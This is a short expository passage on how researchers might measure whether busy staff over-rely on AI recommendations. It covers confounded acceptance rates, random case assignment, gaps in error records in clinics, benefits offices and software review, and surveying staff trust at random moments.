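Acceptance rises by almost three percentage points even though the doctors behave the same way. An analyst who saw only the acceptance rates might conclude that pressure had made the doctors less careful. The comparison is fairer where a computer assigns cases at random, because long and short queues then contain the same mix of cases.

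The records must also show which recommendations were wrong, and workplaces often learn this only for some cases. If a doctor and an AI agree that a scan is clear, nobody may look at it again until the patient falls ill. In a benefits office, staff learn of errors when people appeal, but many of those affected never appeal. Software teams can identify errors more easily, because faulty code approved by a reviewer often causes a failure that someone can trace back to it.

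Ordinary work records don't measure trust, so even a clear rise in overreliance on busy shifts would not show whether trust played a role. Researchers could test whether trust also rises by asking staff a single question about it at random moments during busy and quieter shifts.
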